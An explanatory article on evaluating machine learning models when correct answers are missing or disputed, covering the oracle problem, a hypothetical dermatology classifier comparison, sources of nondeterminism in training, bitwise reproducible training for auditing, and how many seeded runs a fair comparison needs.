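# Measuring the robustness and trustworthiness of machine learning models without an agreed measure of correctness

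## What do robustness and trustworthiness mean when no one can say which answer is right?

Robustness and trustworthiness are two properties by which developers, regulators and users judge machine learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Roughly, a robust model keeps working when conditions change, and a trustworthy model is one that people have good reason to rely on. Researchers have proposed many scores for both properties, most of which start by comparing a model's answer with the one it should have given. When nobody knows the right answer, that comparison is impossible, and it is unclear what a score measures. This problem affects both classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list, and language models, which write text.

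### Training, testing and metrics

To build a classifier that names the skin condition in a photograph, developers collect photographs, each with a label, which is the name of the condition that someone, usually a dermatologist, has assigned to it. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes the usual steps. The developers split the data at random into three non-overlapping sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on the training set come close to the labels. The developers use the validation set to choose settings that the algorithm does not adjust, such as the size of each adjustment step. The test set is not used until the end, when the model's error rate on it provides an estimate of how often the model will err on new photographs of the same sort. The data, model architecture, code and settings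 together make up the training procedure, and each run of the procedure produces one model.

The words "of the same sort" matter a good deal. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that, during development, graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

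A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs on a set of items into a number. The most common one for a classifier is accuracy. For a model f and n test photographs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ,

accuracy = (number of photographs i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n.

The labels yᵢ are the ground truth, the answers that the scorer treats as correct. A label is only as good as the method used to obtain it, but the formula gives a biopsy result and a hurried guess the same weight. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really ‘True’?*, warn against treating such labels as objective when the knowledge behind them is uncertain.

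### Robustness

A bare statement that a model is robust leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. On Freiesleben and Grote's account robustness is a relation, and a complete claim specifies what varies, what should stay fixed, and how to count a change. They write it as an inequality. A target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if and only if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

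M is what varies, such as the brightness of a photograph, and D is the range of variation that matters, perhaps from full daylight to a dim bedroom. do(M = m) means that somebody intervenes to set M to m. T is what should stay fixed, d measures how much it has changed, and α is the largest change the user will accept. The right α depends on how the model is used. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

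The variation may be a perturbation (a deliberate change to an input), a change in where the data come from, or retraining with different random choices. A model can withstand one of these and fail badly under another, so any claim of robustness has to specify the variation.

The inequality does not refer to a correct answer, so whether a test needs ground truth depends on the choice of target. If T is the model's accuracy, the tester needs labels to compute it, whereas if T is the model's prediction, the tester only compares predictions before and after the intervention. Most current evaluations use accuracy or a similar performance score as the target, a practice that *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises as lacking a theoretical justification. But using the prediction as the target also has a weakness. A classifier that answers "eczema" to every photograph never changes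 its prediction, so it would count as perfectly robust despite being useless. Freiesleben and Grote avoid this problem by presupposing that the model already performs well under training conditions, but a stability test cannot confirm this because it is a claim about accuracy.

### Trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is harder to define. Hornischer (2026) notes in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that the European Commission's expert group on AI sets three conditions for calling a system trustworthy: it must comply with the law, respect ethical principles and be robust. His own argument about the limits of robustness assumes only that trustworthiness plausibly implies robustness. If a model fails a relevant robustness test, its users therefore have a reason not to rely on it. Robustness does not imply trustworthiness, however, because the eczema classifier passes such a test and users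 should not rely on it at all.

Trustworthiness can be defined as the degree to which relying on a model is warranted. Researchers cannot measure this directly, so they measure parts of it: robustness, calibration (whether a model that reports 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time) and the faithfulness of explanations (whether the reasons given for a model's answer are the ones that produced it). These parts differ in how much they need ground truth. Calibration, for instance, usually requires labels because it depends on the share of answers that are correct. Whether reliance is warranted also depends on the model's purpose. It may be warranted for a classifier that puts urgent photographs at the top of a dermatologist's pile but not for one that sends patients home.

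### The oracle problem

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. To test a program, someone gives it an input and observes the output, but they must be able to recognise a wrong output for the test to be useful. A procedure that decides whether an output is correct is called an oracle. The term "test oracle" first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect, which is known as the oracle problem. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle can accept the output o for the input i if o = i², but no such formula exists for checking an answer about a photograph of a rash.

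Barr and colleagues define an oracle D as a partial function that returns true or false for some tests and nothing for the rest. A labelled test set fits this definition, since it has no verdict for unlabelled photographs. Barr and colleagues also define an ideal oracle G, which returns the right verdict on every test, though they say nobody can know G in any but the most trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and complete if it accepts everything that is right, G(a) ⇒ D(a). They reserve the term "ground truth" for G. In machine learning, the term usually refers to the label, which is a D because it can be wrong, although scorers treat it as G.

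Researchers can easily build an incomplete oracle by accident. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three general-purpose models with dermatologists. The models answered in free text, so a program translated each diagnosis into one of 370 standard condition names, and any diagnosis it could not translate counted as wrong. When the models saw only photographs, the program translated every diagnosis from two of them. It could not translate about a tenth of the diagnoses from the third, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, because that model tends to word them more specifically, so some correct diagnoses may have been counted as wrong.

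Some faults can be detected without a specification. A crash is nearly always an error, whatever the program is for, and Barr and colleagues call a check for such faults an implicit oracle. But a model that misreads a mole does not crash, and the word "benign" looks the same whether it is true or false. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge each output, and they call this effort the human oracle cost. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, only 56 dealt with cases with no automatic oracle.

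### Unlabelled, disputed and uncheckable answers

Sometimes ground truth is missing only because nobody has done the work to obtain it. With a suspicious mole, a pathologist can usually find the answer by examining tissue under a microscope (histology), but that means cutting into the patient. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* studies magnified skin images that are difficult to diagnose. The source of the label could be traced for 254 of these images, and histology had confirmed 245 of those, so the answer could be obtained even though the images were difficult. Labels are also normally missing when a model is in use. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, point out that no ground truth is available at the moment when a deployed network produces its output.

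In other cases, qualified people have examined the item and given different answers. For *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed tissue images and clinical details of 792 lesions suspected of being melanoma. All eight agreed on 424 of them, or 53.5 percent, and on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas. At least five of the eight agreed in 90.9 percent of cases, so a majority vote would have labelled nearly every lesion and hidden the disagreement. Paying for histology can therefore turn an unlabelled case into a disputed one. Some disputes have no correct answer. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, contrast a picture, which shows either a cat or a dog, with a credit score, which has no true value. If one model gives two applicants the same score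 and another gives them different scores, nobody can say for certain which model is correct.

A question can also have a definite answer that nobody available can check. Suppose a language model writes a proof of several hundred pages in a branch of mathematics that few people know. The proof is either valid or invalid, but mathematicians who cannot follow it have no view on which, so they do not disagree about it. Web search is an older example. Barr and colleagues mention that people once thought search engines untestable. To confirm that a list contains the best pages for a query, somebody would have to read all the others. One group of researchers mined past queries and results for regularities and used those as a partial oracle.

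A remedy for one of these situations may not help with the others. We can pay people to label unlabelled photographs, but whether paying for more labels helps with a disputed photograph depends on why the experts differ. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) distinguish annotation uncertainty, which comes from annotators' mistakes, bias or inexperience, from inherent uncertainty, which arises when the photograph does not contain enough information to determine the condition. More annotators, or better-trained ones, reduce annotation uncertainty but generally not inherent uncertainty. Hiring more people does not help with the proof that nobody can follow.

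When experts disagree, a scorer can instead grade the model against the whole spread of their opinions, but this doesn't work for an unlabelled photograph or an unread proof, because no expert has given an opinion on it. Regularities among outputs, like those the researchers mined for search engines, can be tested without an expert, so they suit answers that nobody can check. They can't resolve a dispute, because two dermatologists can each be entirely consistent and still name different conditions. Scoring every answer as if it were settled isn't safe either. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), when certainty about the ground truth is low, an expert and someone who labels at random may score the same.

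### Models A and B

Suppose a clinic has to choose between two classifiers, A and B, which read skin photographs that patients take at home. The clinic has 10,000 photographs, and three dermatologists have examined 1,000 of them. They named the same condition on 800 and differed on 200. The other 9,000 have no label. These figures are invented, but the setting is realistic. Dolphin and Knowles drew their cases from SCIN, a dataset of 5,033 cases submitted by members of the public in 2023 and reviewed by one to three dermatologists each. Dermatologists disagreed much more often in that study than in this example. On the 78 usable cases, which were harder than the rest, a dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the leading diagnosis of two colleagues only 28.6 percent of the time.

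On the 800 agreed photographs, A matches the dermatologists' diagnosis 720 times (90 percent) and B 688 times (86 percent). The clinic then darkens all 10,000 photographs slightly, as if taken in a dimmer room, and runs both models again. A changes its diagnosis on 15 percent of the photographs and B on 5 percent. In this test, brightness varies, the diagnosis should stay fixed, and the measure of change is the share of photographs that receive a new diagnosis. At a tolerance of 10 percent, B is robust to the darkening and A is not, even though A is more accurate on the agreed photographs.

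The stability test required no labels, so it could use every photograph but could not show which model is right more often in dim light. If the rates of 15 and 5 percent also hold among the 800 agreed photographs, A changes 120 diagnoses there and B changes 40. If all of A's changes replace a right answer with a wrong one, A drops to 600 right answers, or 75 percent, below B's worst possible result of 81 percent. If A's changes instead correct all 80 of its errors and make 40 right answers wrong, A rises to 95 percent, above B's best possible result of 91 percent. The clinic can look up what happened on the 800 photographs but not on the 9,000.

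Real models with similar test results can also behave differently when conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently in deployment. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* reports practical consequences for medical imaging, based on experiments that included a procedure for recognising skin conditions in photographs.

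Dolphin and Knowles found something comparable when they gave models the patient's age, symptoms and other details along with the photographs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the best of their three models, then agreed less with the dermatologists on all four metrics, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed more on all four. On the most lenient metric, which counts a success if any of a model's diagnoses appears on either of two dermatologists' lists, the gap between the two models shrank from 11.6 percentage points to 0.4. The evidence is thin, since with 78 cases Gemini's drop on that metric amounts to about three patients. Extra details, unlike a dimmer room, are also a legitimate reason to change a diagnosis.

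So the clinic has to choose what to compare. A ranks first on accuracy and B ranks first on stability under darkening, and a different perturbation could reverse the order again. Agreeing on a metric's name does not settle the choice either. Pinconschi and colleagues examined tools that try to predict when a deployed network has made a mistake, and found that two of them used the same names for rates that their code computed differently.

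Explaining A's lead in accuracy also requires holding everything else equal. If A's developers had more photographs to train on, the four-point lead may be due to the data and not to the model's design. This hardly matters to a clinic that will install these exact models, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know which training procedure is better. That developer would need more than equal data, because training involves random choices. Another run of A's procedure might have produced a model less accurate than B, or a steadier one.

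## Why do identical training runs produce different models, and how is training made reproducible?

If the developers of model A train it again with the same photographs, architecture, code and settings, they will usually get a different model, partly because of the random choices in training and partly because of rounding. Developers can control the random choices by setting a few numbers. Rounding is harder to control. Training involves an enormous number of additions, and the computer rounds the result of each one. The resulting error depends on the order of the additions, which can change from one run to the next.

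### Random choices

Training a neural network adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. The software processes the photographs in small groups called batches. For each batch, it computes the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

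*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes where chance enters training. The software draws the initial weights at random, so two runs may settle on different solutions. It also shuffles the data, so the batches differ between runs. Many developers also use data augmentation, which randomly alters the photographs, such as by cropping them, and dropout, which sets a random subset of the network's internal values to zero during training. They do this deliberately because it tends to make the finished model perform better on new data.

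These choices all come from a random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Two runs with the same generator and the same seed make the same choices. Without a fixed seed, the choices vary between runs, and an unlucky set can make training fail. Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, 16 times. The best model reached 99.0 percent accuracy and the worst 8.6 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. Four of the 16 models stayed below 20 percent, which the researchers attribute to the initial weights.

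### Rounding and the order of addition

Fixing the seed does not make two runs identical. Computers usually store the numbers in a network in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Around 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, and

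(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1.

In ordinary arithmetic the grouping makes no difference. In floating-point arithmetic it does, which is why mathematicians say that floating-point addition is not associative.

Most training happens on GPUs, processors that carry out thousands of calculations at once. To add up a long list, a GPU splits the list among many parallel threads. In some operations, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as the thread finishes, so the order of addition depends on which threads finish first and can differ between two runs on the same machine.

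Training software also chooses between kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. A library often contains several kernels for the same operation, and many libraries time them at the start of a run and keep the fastest. If two are nearly equal in speed, the library may choose a different one in the next run, which may add the numbers in a different order. Loading data in parallel can also change the order in which photographs reach the network, even with the same seed, if several processes prepare the photographs and send each one as soon as it is ready.

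Changing the hardware introduces more differences. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit arithmetic. Two NVIDIA GPUs each compute

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001.

The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020, but an L40S returns 0. Software also varies. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) points out that two widely used mathematical libraries compute logarithms with different precision, and that a compiler may rewrite (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c, which is the same in algebra but not after rounding.

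### How a small error grows

These errors would hardly matter if they stayed small, but every step of training starts from the weights that the last step produced. Consider a single weight w, with loss L(w) and step size η. Each step computes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η L′(wₜ).

If two runs differ by a tiny amount δₜ at step t, then one step later they differ by approximately

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − η L″(wₜ)) δₜ.

The difference shrinks if the step is small enough and the loss curves upwards, like the bottom of a bowl, because L″ is positive there. It grows where the loss curves downwards, like the top of a hill, because L″ is negative. If the factor in brackets averaged 1.01 for 1,500 steps, an initial difference of 0.0000001 would become about 0.3. These figures are only an illustration, since a real network has millions of weights that affect one another, and the factor keeps changing.

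Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, tested whether rounding alone can make two training runs produce different models. They trained ten small image classifiers, varying only the order of the data. In one version, every batch contained all 50,000 training images, so each step used the same images in every run and their order could affect the result only through rounding. The ten trained models still classified some test images differently.

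### How different the models are

Pham and colleagues carried out 2,304 training runs in sets of 16, using six networks, three image datasets and several versions of the software. All runs in a set used the same machine, data and settings. In some sets they let the random choices vary, and in others they fixed every random seed so that only the software and hardware could cause differences.

For the smallest network, LeNet1, fixing the seeds cut the largest gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 16 runs from 10.8 percentage points to 0.1. It did not reduce the gap for the largest network, WideResNet-28-10, which sorts photographs into 100 classes. The largest gap there was 2.8 points without fixed seeds and 2.9 points with them (from 77.3 to 80.2 percent). Rounding and scheduling alone produced the variation that remained after the seeds were fixed.

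The gap between the best and worst of 16 runs is an extreme, though, and the standard deviation in the fixed-seed case was only about 0.7 points. Scores for single classes varied more. On photographs of camels, the most accurate of those 16 models got 19 of the 21 test images right (90.5 percent), and the least accurate got 8 (38.1 percent). Each image accounted for almost five percentage points, and this was the largest gap among many classes and many sets of runs. Pham and colleagues argue that a shortage of images does not explain the gap, because other classes were about as small, but that shows only that camels were not unusually rare. The two models classified at least 11 camels differently, but a gap of 50 points should not be expected in a typical class.

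Zhuang and colleagues looked at individual predictions as well. They trained the same networks with only the random choices left free, with only the rounding left free, and with both, usually ten times each. To compare two models f₁ and f₂ they used churn, the share of test items on which the models give different answers:

churn(f₁, f₂) = (number of items i for which f₁(xᵢ) ≠ f₂(xᵢ)) / n.

This is the clinic's stability test with retraining in place of darkening, and it requires no labels either.

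ResNet-50, a standard network, averaged 76.6 percent accuracy on the large ImageNet image collection in all three conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points or less. Yet two models from the same procedure disagreed on 14.9 percent of the test images when only the random choices varied, and on 14.7 percent when only the rounding varied. Two models can disagree this often and still be equally accurate. Among 1,000 images, for example, the first model might be right and the second wrong on 60, the reverse might hold for another 60, and both might be wrong in different ways on 27 more. The models would then be equally accurate but disagree on 147 images, a churn of 14.7 percent.

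Fixing only the seeds left nearly as much disagreement as fixing only the arithmetic. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that removing one source of noise does little unless developers remove the others too.

They also found that accuracy within a class varied much more than overall accuracy. The standard deviation for the least stable class was up to 23 times that of overall accuracy in a dataset with 100 classes, and up to 4 times in one with 10. Averaging explains some of this difference. If 100 equally large classes varied independently and by the same amount, their average would vary only a tenth as much as any one of them. For 10 classes the expected ratio is about 3.2, so a maximum of 4 is not surprising.

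Training runs can vary much more in their results for a small group of people than for the data as a whole. In a collection of celebrity portraits, men with the attribute that the models had to detect made up 0.8 percent of the training data. Across training runs, the rate at which models missed the attribute in men had a standard deviation 4.6 times that for the whole collection. A clinic with few photographs of dark skin could face the same problem, and the overall accuracy would not reveal it.

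Both studies used image classifiers that are now old and small, and Zhuang and colleagues did not examine training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large language models. Large language models rely on the same floating-point additions, so the mechanism applies to them too, but the percentages from these studies do not.

### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible training

Researchers use "reproducible" for two standards. Training is deterministic if it gives the same model each time on the same machine with the same software, and bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same model, down to the last bit, on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) stresses that a run can repeat exactly on one GPU and still produce a different model on another type of GPU.

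PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has a deterministic mode. It replaces operations whose order can vary with versions whose order is fixed, and stops with an error if no such version exists. PyTorch's developers guarantee identical results only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Yang and colleagues also show that two kernels can each give the same result every time and still differ from one another, because each adds numbers in its own fixed order.

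*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large language model near the frontier, traces most variation between runs to additions whose order depends on timing, mainly in the calculation of gradients. In one such operation, many parts of the GPU used to add their results directly to a shared total. The developers gave each part its own storage area and then added up the contents in a fixed order. They value determinism mainly for finding faults. If the loss suddenly jumps during training, they can repeat the run exactly and look for the numerical cause.

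Bitwise reproducibility across hardware takes more work, and two projects attempt it. RepDL, an open-source library from Microsoft Research, provides reproducible versions of PyTorch's operations. The company Gensyn used its own library, RepOps, to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Both projects first address the order of summation.

**Every device has to add the same numbers in the same order.** This could slow down a GPU, which is fast because it does many calculations at once. Xie and colleagues avoid most of this slowdown by running different sums in parallel while computing each one from start to finish in order. A single layer of ResNet-50 needs 802,816 separate sums for one image, which is enough to occupy all 6,912 cores of an A100 GPU. When there are too few sums to keep every core busy, RepDL offers a second fixed order, which adds the numbers in pairs,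 then adds those totals in pairs, and so on.

Many processors can compute a × b + c either in a single operation that rounds once, or as a multiplication and an addition that round separately. The two methods can give different results. With three significant decimal digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.00880 if only the final result is rounded, but 0.01 if the product, 5.6088, is first rounded to 5.61. Open-1B disables the combined operation on all devices, while RepDL uses it because it is faster and more precise. Either choice works as long as every device follows it, but a model trained with one library would generally not match a model trained with the other.

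RepDL also rounds the results of basic functions such as logarithms as if the computer had first worked out the exact value. Open-1B's developers also had to handle numbers extremely close to zero, which Apple's GPUs replace with zero but NVIDIA's keep by default. RepOps therefore replaces them with zero on all hardware. In general, Donaghy and colleagues adopt the behaviour of the least capable device, even on hardware that could do better.

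The same seed can give different random numbers on different devices because each manufacturer supplies its own generator. On an NVIDIA GPU, the numbers may also depend on how the software divides the work among threads. RepOps uses a generator that keeps no running state and computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i. The five-hundredth number is therefore the same no matter which device computes it or when.

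**The order of the training data can be made independent of the number of GPUs.** Ordinary data loaders often give each GPU its own shuffled share of the data, so adding a GPU changes the batches. For Open-1B, the developers instead used the seed to arrange the training text into one sequence of numbered pieces, W₀, W₁, W₂, …, before dividing it among the GPUs. With R GPUs, piece m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. W₁₀ goes to GPU 2 when there are four GPUs and to GPU 4 when there are six, but each training step uses the same pieces in both cases.

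**Ordered communication between machines.** After each GPU has computed gradients from its share of the data, the GPUs must add them together. Standard communication software chooses an order that suits the network connections. Open-1B was trained on six machines with eight GPUs each. Within a machine, the software added the gradients in order of GPU number. Between machines, it combined them in pairs:

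((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅),

where g₀ is the gradient from the first machine and g₅ that from the last. A single computer can later work through the same sum in the same order.

### The cost

Fixing the order of addition prevents developers from using whichever kernel is fastest. On a GPU released in 2017, Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic mode took 101 percent of the normal GPU time for one common network and 185 percent for another. In the worst case, an artificial network on an older GPU, it took 746 percent. The slowdown was smaller on newer GPUs in their tests, and software has improved since. Yang and colleagues built a fixed order of addition into a compiler and came within 10 percent of the normal speed on 19 of 27 kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its own kernels as minimal but gives no figure.

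Agreement across different kinds of hardware costs far more. Donaghy and colleagues measured how many tokens (words or pieces of words) per second they could train on with optimised PyTorch and with their reproducible software:

| Machines (8 GPUs each) | PyTorch, 16-bit | Reproducible, 16-bit | Reproducible, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

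Open-1B was trained with the 8-bit version, which was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap narrowed on six machines because the slow connections between them took away a larger share of PyTorch's speed.

These ratios also understate the slowdown, because they compare 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit arithmetic. At equal precision, the reproducible software was 12.2 times slower on one machine and 8.8 times slower on six. The 8-bit format helps because it turns the largest multiplications into whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result. But it also changes the model. By the end of training, the loss was about 2.6 and differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch run on the same data.

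Partly because of the expense, Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used to pretrain OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B averages 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. Most developers would find that gap hard to accept unless they needed to prove to outsiders how they trained a model.

Xie and colleagues call RepDL's slowdown mild but give no measurements. Their library works only with 32-bit numbers, which is a serious limit because developers usually train large models at lower precision, where the arithmetic varies more between processors.

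### Replaying a run to audit it

Open-1B's developers accepted this trade-off so that other people could check their work. A developer who publishes a model and its training data could also have trained the model on undisclosed data, such as a few examples that plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour). Ordinary retraining on the published data cannot rule this out, because it would produce a slightly different model even if the developer had been honest.

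Gensyn's software computed a hash at every training step. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if even one bit of the data changes. Each hash covered the batch, the weights, the gradients and the state of the optimiser, which updates the weights. Gensyn published the hashes with the training data and a copy of the model from every hundredth step. To check a step, an auditor rebuilds its batches and repeats the work of the 48 GPUs one after another on a single computer. The auditor then adds the gradients in the original order, updates the weights and compares the resulting hash with the published one. Computing the hashes took about six seconds per step. Including that time, training on six machines was about 6.7 times slower than with PyTorch.

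The developers used this check themselves when engineering problems forced them to complete the run in seven segments. Whenever they repeated steps after a restart, they compared the new hashes with the old ones.

Replaying all 80,957 steps on one computer is not feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want to divide the steps among many auditors. The guarantee covers only the steps that the auditors check. If they check a random 90 percent and somebody has tampered with one step, there is a 10 percent chance that they miss it.

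Badash and colleagues propose a method that lets the developer keep using fast kernels and leaves the extra work to the auditor, who must know which GPU the developer used. They ran tests to work out exactly how several NVIDIA GPUs round and add when multiplying matrices, then wrote software that imitates this on an ordinary processor. In their tests, the software reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices perfectly. The method covers matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the work in training, but auditing a whole run also requires knowing the order of all other operations.

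In software testing terms, a hash comparison is an oracle for whether the developer carried out a training step as declared, not for whether the resulting model gives correct answers.

### The same wrong model twice

If the clinic's training data label an early melanoma as a harmless mole, a bitwise reproducible procedure will learn from that wrong label in the same way every time. An auditor can establish which data went into the model, and so where a bias might have come from, but Donaghy and colleagues accept that auditing does not remove biases from the model.

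Reproducible training helps more with comparisons. Open-1B's developers had fixed the order of the training text, so they could give the 16-bit PyTorch run the same batches in the same order. A difference in the data therefore could not explain why the two losses drifted apart. The developers of A and B could similarly train both on the same photographs in the same order, which would rule out the possibility that B had received an easier sequence.

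But an exact replay of A only confirms what happened with one seed. Open-1B's developers used seed 42 throughout, and their hashes contain no information about how good the model would have been with seed 43. Evaluation results can vary too. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter language model varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the number and type of GPUs and the number of questions processed together.

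Using the same seed for two procedures does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose a developer changes one setting in A and trains again with the same seed. Besides its intended effect, the change slightly alters the weights at the first step, and that difference can grow just as a rounding error does. The difference between the two finished models therefore reflects both the value of the change and luck, even when training is perfectly reproducible. In an example from Pham and colleagues, ResNet56 averaged 91.2 percent and ResNet38 90.3 percent over 16 runs with fixed seeds. But the worst run of ResNet56 scored 90.4 percent and the best run of ResNet38 91.4 percent, so a researcher who trained each network once could have ranked them the wrong way round. Robustness scores also vary between runs, so a developer comparing procedures has to train each of them several times with different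 seeds.

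## How many training runs does a fair comparison of two models need?

The number of runs needed depends on how much a procedure's score varies between runs and how small a difference the developer wants to detect. If the variation and the difference are about the same size, each procedure needs about 16 runs. Some robustness scores require more than 100 runs per procedure. Reproducible training does not lower these numbers, because an exact repeat gives the same score again rather than a new sample from the procedure's distribution of scores.

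### A hundred runs of one procedure

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, examined these distributions in more detail than most researchers do. They report that researchers usually train a network three to ten times, whereas they ran 186 experiments of 100 runs each. The networks classified images in 28 experiments and forecast a series of measurements, such as road traffic or the temperature of electrical transformers, in the other 158. They used deterministic training, so only the seed varied within an experiment, and they used the same 100 seeds in every experiment.

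They call a network robust if its performance varies little between seeds. They measured three features of each set of 100 scores:

- For spread, they used the range (the gap between the best and worst run) and the standard deviation, which reflects how far a typical run lies from the average.
- Skewness measures asymmetry. It is zero for a symmetrical distribution, and negative if the long tail is on the low side.
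- To count outliers, they took the scores Q₁ and Q₃ that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. An outlier lies below Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) or above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁).

Average accuracy was a poor predictor of how much accuracy varied between training runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the ResNet20 network averaged 91.2 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. The deeper ResNet56 averaged 92.1 percent, but its standard deviation was 0.61 points and five of its 100 runs were low outliers. ResNet110, the deepest, had the highest average, 93.6 percent, and the lowest standard deviation, 0.17 points.

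Across all 28 image experiments, the correlation between average error and range was 0.21, which Coakley and Gundersen could not distinguish from zero. For forecasting it was 0.42, so models with lower average error tended to have a smaller range, but average error accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in range. Both correlations pool several datasets, and differences between datasets may have hidden or created part of the relationship.

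Many statistical methods assume that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Coakley and Gundersen tested 122 distributions and found that 71 departed from it: 12 of 28 for images and 59 of 94 for forecasting. After correcting for running several tests, they found that departures were significantly more common than not only for forecasting. But 12 departures are still many more than the one or two that a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would have flagged if all 28 image distributions had been normal. Most of the 12 were mild, so a normal curve is a tolerable approximation for these image classifiers.

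An outlier count is hard to interpret without the range or standard deviation, because a run counts as an outlier only relative to the spread of its own network's results. Coakley and Gundersen conclude that forecasting networks are less robust than image classifiers trained from scratch, because the forecasting networks had an average of 2.8 unusually bad runs in 100 and the classifiers had 1.0. In one forecasting task, however, 14 of the 100 runs of a small network called NLinear counted as unusually bad, although all 100 errors lay within 0.0023 of one another. Autoformer, a much larger network, had only one such run, but its errors spanned a range 25 times as wide. In another task, NLinear's unusually bad runs did matter. Its average error was slightly lower than iTransformer's (0.428 against 0.433), but its range was nearly nine times as wide.

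When two procedures perform similarly, variation between training runs can reverse their order. Coakley and Gundersen describe two systems for finding names in text that had published scores of 90.94 and 91.21 percent. When Reimers and Gurevych ran both systems many times with different seeds, the one with the lower published score did better. Bouthillier and colleagues (2019), quoted by Coakley and Gundersen, concluded that in image classification the model that wins with one seed will often lose with another, especially on simpler datasets.

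### Robustness scores can vary more than accuracy

Accuracy on ordinary test data often varies less between training runs than a model's other scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much.

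Other perturbations produced less variation, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points for reduced contrast and 0.3 for altered brightness. For a larger network with more training data, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for pixelation and 1.9 for contrast, so a different perturbation produced the most variation. A developer therefore cannot take the standard deviation from one robustness test and apply it to another. Accuracy on ordinary images was only weakly related to accuracy on altered ones, so a developer also cannot use it to pick out the runs that do well on altered images.

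Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report much larger variation in certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no change up to a stated size alters the model's answer. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and ten to recognise frost in photographs of Mars, varying only the seed within each group. They then tried to certify each network on 100 inputs, so each input counts for one percentage point.

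At the perturbation size where the ten digit networks varied most, the program certified an average of 54.3 inputs out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 28.8 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. Their accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points for certified robustness and 0.198 points for accuracy.

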